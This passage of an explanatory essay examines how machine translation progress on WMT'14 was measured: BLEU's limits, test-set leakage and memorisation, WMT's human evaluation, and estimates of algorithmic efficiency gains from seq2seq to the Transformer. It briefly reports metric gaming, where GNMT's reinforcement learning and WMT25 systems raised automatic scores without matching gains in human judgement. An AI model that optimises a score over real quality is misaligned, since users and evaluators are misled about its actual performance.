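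| GNMT ensemble after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human reference | – | 4.82 |

Raters saw a clear improvement from phrase-based to neural translation, which raised BLEU by 3.35 points and closed about 60 per cent of the gap to the human translation. Reinforcement learning raised BLEU by another 0.81 points, but raters noticed no further improvement.

The raters may have missed a small improvement because the sample had only 500 sentences. But the refinement stage rewarded something close to BLEU, and a model can raise such a reward without translating any better. Because of this doubt, Google's researchers left the stage out of their experiments on the company's own translation data.

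One of their examples shows a difference in meaning that BLEU doesn't measure. The English sentence says that recent events have "unnerved" foreign investors, and the reference uses *ébranlé* (shaken). The phrase-based system wrote *inquiété* (worried), and the raters gave its sentence a 5. GNMT's sentence got a 2 because it used *attiré* (attracted), which reverses the meaning. Neither verb matches the reference, so BLEU penalises both equally at that position.

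The reference isn't always the best translation, either. In another example, the raters gave GNMT's version a 6 and the human reference a 5, yet GNMT's BLEU score would drop for every departure from that reference.

### When the source text is itself a translation

The half of newstest2014 whose English was translated from French or German may be easier to translate, because translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and to keep traces of the original language's phrasing. A high score on that half means the system's output is close to what the journalist originally wrote.

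This matters when a method helps one half more than the other. If a method gains four points on the translated half and nothing on the original half, the overall score rises by about two points, but someone translating an English newspaper sees no improvement.

Back-translation produces training pairs with a translated source and an original target, as in the translated half of the test set. Part of the jump to 35.0 on English–German may therefore come from this match. Scoring the two halves separately would show how much.

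WMT has since dropped the mixed design. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used only texts originally written in the source language, because translated sources can make an evaluation less accurate.

### A decade with one public test

Researchers have tested on the same 3,003 sentences since 2014, which can inflate scores even if nobody cheats. If many groups try many ideas and publish the ones that do well on newstest2014, some of those ideas will do well only because they happen to suit those sentences. Choosing settings on a separate development set, as Google did for GNMT, reduces the problem within a paper but not across the field. Nobody knows how large this effect is on WMT'14, but it probably accounts for at most a small part of a ten-point rise.

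Leakage into training data can do far more damage. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of planting test sentences in the training data of language models. They first searched their data and found that about 10 per cent of the test examples had already leaked into it by accident. After removing those, they trained clean models with one billion and eight billion parameters. They then continued training from checkpoints with WMT'23 test examples mixed in, varying the number of copies, the timing and whether the examples included the source, the translation or both.

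Training on the test's source sentences together with their translations raised BLEU by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and up to 30 for the larger one. Training on only the sources or only the translations had little consistent effect. Kocyigit and colleagues also tested the models on WMT'24 sentences that they had not planted in the training data, to check whether the models had learned to translate better from good examples. The gains on the leaked test were up to 26 points larger, so most of the improvement was memorisation.

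The timing of the test examples also mattered. Concentrating them early in training produced a huge jump in scores that faded as training went on. Scattering them through the data inflated scores for longest, and this is also the more likely pattern for a test set that has been copied around the web.

Newstest2014 has had much longer to spread than the WMT'23 set. The classic results from 2014 to 2017 are largely safe from this problem because those models were trained on fixed corpora that WMT released for the contest.

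### The case for BLEU

BLEU remained in use despite these problems because it is practical for daily work. Once a reference translation exists, scoring takes seconds and costs almost nothing. Anyone with the same output and settings gets the same score, whereas a second group of human judges may give different ratings. A researcher who wants to compare twenty versions of a model in a week has little choice but to use an automatic measure.

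Large BLEU gaps also tend to agree with human judgement, as they did for GNMT and the phrase-based system. Small gaps are less reliable, even when they are statistically significant. In WMT'20's Japanese–English contest, one system led another by 1.1 BLEU points, a lead that Marie and colleagues found significant. Yet the other system scored slightly higher both on chrF, which compares short sequences of characters instead of words, and in the human evaluation.

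BLEU is a reasonable way to spot big advances and, if the data and scoring script stay the same, to check whether a change to one's own system helped. It is a poor way to identify the best of several strong systems from different laboratories.

### How WMT judges systems today

Newer automatic measures than BLEU can also give misleading rankings. Many current systems generate several candidate translations and use a learned quality measure to choose one. Ranking systems with a similar measure then favours those that chose their translations this way. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned of this bias in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, before the human results were available. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges then rated it considerably below the top systems. The same problem had occurred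 on a smaller scale with GNMT's reinforcement learning nine years earlier.

WMT'25 used professional annotators for its official results. For most language pairs, they marked each error as minor or major and then gave the passage an overall score, a method called Error Span Annotation. The organisers chose recent texts to limit leakage, selected difficult ones where they had enough material, and supplied whole documents instead of isolated sentences. Human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. When systems match or beat the reference, closeness to the reference is no longer a good measure of quality.

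For 2026, the organisers planned to show annotators several translations at once. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) had tested this on English–Japanese translations from WMT'25. When annotators saw three translations instead of one, the average time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the typical difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20 to 17 points out of 100. A translation scored very slightly lower when shown next to a stronger one. As in 2014, annotators see translations side by side, but they now score each one instead of only ranking them.

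WMT (2026) also promised that humans would evaluate every submitted system except broken outliers, and that there would be no preliminary automatic ranking. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the evaluation produced 102,060 scored items and 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems. Many language pairs had no human reference, and the references that did exist were machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected. BLEU can't be computed for a pair without any reference.

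## How much algorithmic progress did WMT'14 show, and how far does one benchmark generalise?

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that the Transformer needed 61 times less training compute than seq2seq to reach the same English–French score, and nine times less than GNMT. The 61-fold figure could be as low as 12 or as high as 185, depending on how one counts each model's compute. Later studies suggest that such gains grow with the amount of compute and shrink when the older model is stronger, so neither figure is a general rate of AI progress.

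### Fixing the score and comparing the compute

Hernandez and Brown held the score fixed and compared the compute needed to reach it, whereas most machine-learning papers report a higher score and say little about the compute used. Their efficiency factor is the compute an older model used to reach a score, divided by the compute a newer model needed to reach the same score. They counted compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as additions and multiplications, so faster chips alone do not change the factor. If the two models are *t* months apart, the doubling time is *t* divided by the base-2 logarithm of the factor.

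Hernandez and Brown's main example was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the boom in neural image recognition, had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1 per cent of test pictures. They trained most of the later networks themselves and noted when each one matched AlexNet's accuracy. The most efficient, EfficientNet from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would have cut costs by a factor of 11.

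For WMT'14, they combined existing compute estimates with two points from the Transformer's learning curves, which show its score during training. They trained no translation models themselves. Niki Parmar, one of the Transformer's designers, supplied the two points from the unpublished curves.

### The two translation results

A full training run of the base Transformer took $3.3\times10^{18}$ FLOPs, and the model reached seq2seq's score about 20 per cent of the way through. Seq2seq took $4.0\times10^{19}$ FLOPs. The efficiency factor is therefore

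$$\frac{4.0\times10^{19}}{0.20\times 3.3\times10^{18}} \approx 61$$

That is almost six doublings in three years, or one every six months.

The second comparison uses the big Transformer, whose full run took $2.3\times10^{19}$ FLOPs, and GNMT, which took $1.4\times10^{20}$. The big Transformer reached GNMT's score 68 per cent of the way through:

$$\frac{1.4\times10^{20}}{0.68\times 2.3\times10^{19}} \approx 9$$

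A factor of nine is a little over three doublings, and the models are about a year apart, so the doubling time is about four months. According to the paper's appendix, the "base" model reached "Seq2Seq level" at 68 per cent. This must be a copying error, because the compute figure is for the big model and the base model never reached GNMT's score.

The compute estimate for GNMT may be too low. The target is 39.92 BLEU, which GNMT reached only after six days of ordinary training and about three days of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's earlier survey of training runs, *AI and compute* (2018), assumed that each of GNMT's 96 chips performed about 2.8 trillion operations per second. At that speed, six days of training take $1.4\times10^{20}$ FLOPs and nine days take $2.1\times10^{20}$. Including the reinforcement learning would raise the estimated efficiency gain from a factor of 9 to about 13.

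### How far the 61 depends on the accounting

The seq2seq estimate also comes from *AI and compute*, which estimated the training compute of a single LSTM in two ways. The first took ten days of training on eight chips, each capable of 3.5 trillion operations per second, and assumed that they ran at 33 per cent of that speed, which gave $8.1\times10^{18}$ FLOPs. The second counted the operations needed per word and gave $7.3\times10^{18}$, although the factors it lists multiply to $1.1\times10^{19}$. OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three.

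Neither figure is close to $4.0\times10^{19}$. The explanation is in OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public tracker that Hernandez and Brown opened for efficiency records. Its entry is labelled "Seq2Seq (Ensemble)" and lists exactly five times the compute of the first estimate for one LSTM. The factor of 61 therefore includes the compute for all five models in the ensemble that scored 34.81.

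Counting all five training runs is fair if the target is 34.81, because no single LSTM scored above 30.59. But training the same model five times uses a lot of compute to gain four points. If we count only one run, the factor is about 12. That is too low for a target of 30.59, because the Transformer must have passed that score before it reached 34.81. The published figures don't show when it did.

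The compute estimates for the two models also assume different chip speeds. The Transformer paper multiplied training time by 9.5 trillion operations per second per chip, which is close to the chip's full rated speed, but real training runs well below that. If the Transformer's chips also achieved 33 per cent of their rated speed, the model used about a third of the stated compute, and the estimated factor of algorithmic progress triples.

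| Compute charged to seq2seq | Transformer's chips near full speed | Transformer's chips at 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Five LSTMs | 61 | 185 |
| One LSTM | 12 | 37 |

Only the 61 is a published result. The other three values come from repeating the same division with different inputs.

The right-hand column may be too high, because seq2seq's chips probably achieved less than 33 per cent utilisation. The operation count that seemed to confirm this figure includes about 380 million multiplications per word, roughly one per parameter. But more than half of the parameters are in word tables, and looking up a word takes no multiplication.

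The doubling time varies much less than the factor. A factor of 12 over three years means a doubling every ten months, and a factor of 185 means one every five months. Both doubling times are shorter than the 16 months for ImageNet.

The method also counts the older model's whole training run, but counts the newer model's only until it matches the older model's score. This inflates the factor if the older model had nearly finished improving long before its run ended. AlexNet reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its designers had stopped there, the ImageNet factor would have been 30 instead of 44. Seq2seq may also have kept training long after it had nearly finished improving. On the other hand, the Transformer's designers tuned it for the best final score, and it might have reached 34.81 sooner with settings chosen for speed. On ImageNet,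 a smoother schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

Even if the figure of 61 were exact, it would reflect more than network design, because the Transformer also used subword units and was trained on three times as many sentence pairs as seq2seq. The tracker's rules do not restrict training data for translation. The comparison with GNMT isolates network design better, because GNMT had both advantages too.

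### Why Hernandez and Brown thought their figures too low

Hernandez and Brown had only a few measurements, all on tasks that had attracted heavy investment and on which researchers agreed that progress had been large. They expected similar rates of progress on similar tasks, but said that some reasoning tasks might show only small gains. They also counted only the compute used in the final training run, not in the experiments that led to it.

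Still, Hernandez and Brown thought that the method understates progress, mainly because it starts counting only once a capability exists. It uses Seq2seq as the baseline, so it doesn't count the progress Seq2seq made by making neural translation competitive. They gave the example of Go, where scaling up DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play video games, to match AlphaGo might have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute or more. Nobody ran that experiment, so the gain isn't in any table. They guessed that new capabilities might represent a hundredfold gain or more.

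The translation result mattered most in Hernandez and Brown's estimate of "effective compute", which combines growth in hardware use with growth in efficiency. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and ImageNet efficiency had improved 25-fold, for a combined increase of 7.5 million-fold. Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was probably too low for the most advanced systems, and cited the roughly 60-fold efficiency gain in translation over three years.

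Even with the least favourable accounting, translation improved faster than ImageNet. Three years at ImageNet's rate would bring about a fivefold gain, while comparing a single LSTM with the Transformer gives a 12-fold gain. But translation was a favourable case, because the Transformer's designers built it for translation and tested it on WMT'14. Its gain there is therefore weak evidence of progress on the average task.

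They hoped the tracker would make such measurements routine, and invited anyone to submit a more efficient model that matched seq2seq's or GNMT's score, with supporting calculations. A copy of the tracker from June 2025, five years later, lists only the two original WMT'14 comparisons, and the folder for outside calculations contains a single placeholder file.

### A different score gives a different rate

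In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) object that the measured rate depends heavily on the chosen score. An old model can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so better algorithms seem to save little. If the target is too hard for the old model to reach with any realistic amount of compute, almost all the improvement is attributed to algorithms. Using a statistical model of ImageNet results, they calculated that the compute needed halves every 7.7 months for 60 per cent accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88 per cent.

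Hernandez and Brown had checked for this on ImageNet, where efficiency doubled every 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy and every 17 months at a second, higher target. Two targets are a limited check, however, and the WMT'14 results cannot add to it because each score is tied to a different older model. In an extreme case, the base Transformer needed 61 times less compute than seq2seq to reach 34.81 BLEU, but it finished training at 38.1, so it has no efficiency factor at GNMT's 39.92.

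### Estimates from many language models

One way around the choice of target is to fit a single formula to many models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on how well they predict the next word of Wikipedia articles and news text. Their formula starts from a scaling law, which relates a model's prediction error to its number of parameters *N* and the amount of training text *D*. They then let both count for more each year:

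$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here *L* is the error, *Y* is the year of publication, and *a* and *b* measure how quickly algorithms improve. The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given error halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

The halving time of six months from seq2seq to the Transformer falls within that interval, as does the ten months for a single LSTM. The four months from GNMT to the Transformer does not, but two models a year apart hardly establish a trend. Ho and colleagues also estimated a 7.2-fold gain from the Transformer alone, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. This need not contradict the 61-fold gain, which includes everything else that changed in translation over three years.

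Estimates of algorithmic progress can be biased even when they draw on many models. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Parker Whitfill argues that estimates of this type may be about nine times too high. Such estimates divide the yearly improvement by the measured benefit of more training data. If developers' choices of data are related to the quality of their algorithms, that benefit can look much smaller than it does in controlled experiments, which exaggerates progress.

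Pairwise comparisons remain very noisy even on a broader measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of capability and, among other methods, looks for models that match earlier ones with less compute. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, these pairwise comparisons give yearly gains from 2-fold to 400-fold.

### The gain depends on scale and baseline

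All these calculations assume that an improvement is worth the same factor at any model size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size on the same web text. In a revised analysis from November 2026, they put the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 7.9-fold at the smallest scale they report and 29-fold at a lower error. Extrapolated to 2017 levels of compute, the advantage is about 77-fold.

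The reason is that the Transformer's error falls faster as compute *C* grows. After subtracting the part of the error that no model can remove, they fitted $39.7\,C^{-0.067}$ for the LSTM and $74.9\,C^{-0.089}$ for a Transformer close to the 2017 design. Setting the two errors equal gives the Transformer's efficiency factor over an LSTM trained with *C* FLOPs:

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{39.7}{74.9}\right)^{1/0.089} C^{\,1-0.067/0.089} \approx 0.0008\; C^{\,0.25}$$

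Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the factor by about 1.8. One seq2seq run used about $8\times10^{18}$ FLOPs, and at that level of compute the fitted curves imply a factor of roughly 40 for the 2017 design and 45 for a modern one. With a thousandth of the compute, the 2017 design's factor would be only about 7. The same change of architecture could therefore have looked far less important in a small 2014 experiment than in a large one.

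A factor of 40 is similar to the WMT'14 figures, but it cannot confirm them. It is calculated from rounded coefficients and extrapolates almost a hundredfold beyond the largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained. Their LSTMs had one layer and predicted English text, while the seq2seq LSTMs had four layers and translated text. They also say that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

Measured progress depends as much on the older model used for comparison as on scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each word. The series seems to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers of the same size stays constant at twofold.

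The big Transformer's advantage on WMT'14 shrinks to about a factor of two in GPU time when it is compared with RNMT+, a recurrent model that uses the Transformer's training techniques.

### Replies and new estimates in 2026

Economists and forecasters care about scale dependence because it determines whether algorithms would keep improving if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding as conclusive. The usual approach models capability as compute *T* multiplied by algorithmic quality *A*. As an extreme alternative, the paper considers $\min(A,T)\cdot T$, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them.

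Epoch AI is more cautious in its essay. It finds the evidence for scale dependence substantial but objects to "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude from one study. Including error margins, published estimates of progress in training efficiency range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Epoch AI's own guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to 50-fold, and it attributes much of the gain to better training data.

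*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, applies the argument about baselines to the eight-month halving time of Ho and colleagues. It argues that this rate is mostly an artefact of one-time changes, chiefly the switch to the Transformer, whose benefits increase with model size. It estimates that all later improvements to the core learning method together amount to probably less than a tenfold gain since 2018.

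Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, uses the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues. With compute fixed at $10^{18}$ FLOPs, efficiency doubled about every 13 months between 2017 and 2025, compared with 7 months when compute grew as it did historically. Nearly all of the fixed-compute gain came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer.

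In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han measured progress after that switch in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 with up to $10^{19}$ FLOPs, almost the compute of one seq2seq run, and scored them on ten fairly easy question-answering tests. Over six years, better models brought a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency and better data brought a 12-fold gain. Together they amount to 1.57-fold a year, or a doubling about every 18 months, which is much slower than any estimate from the WMT'14 results. Patel and Han warn that other tests could give very different figures and that some improvements help only in larger models.
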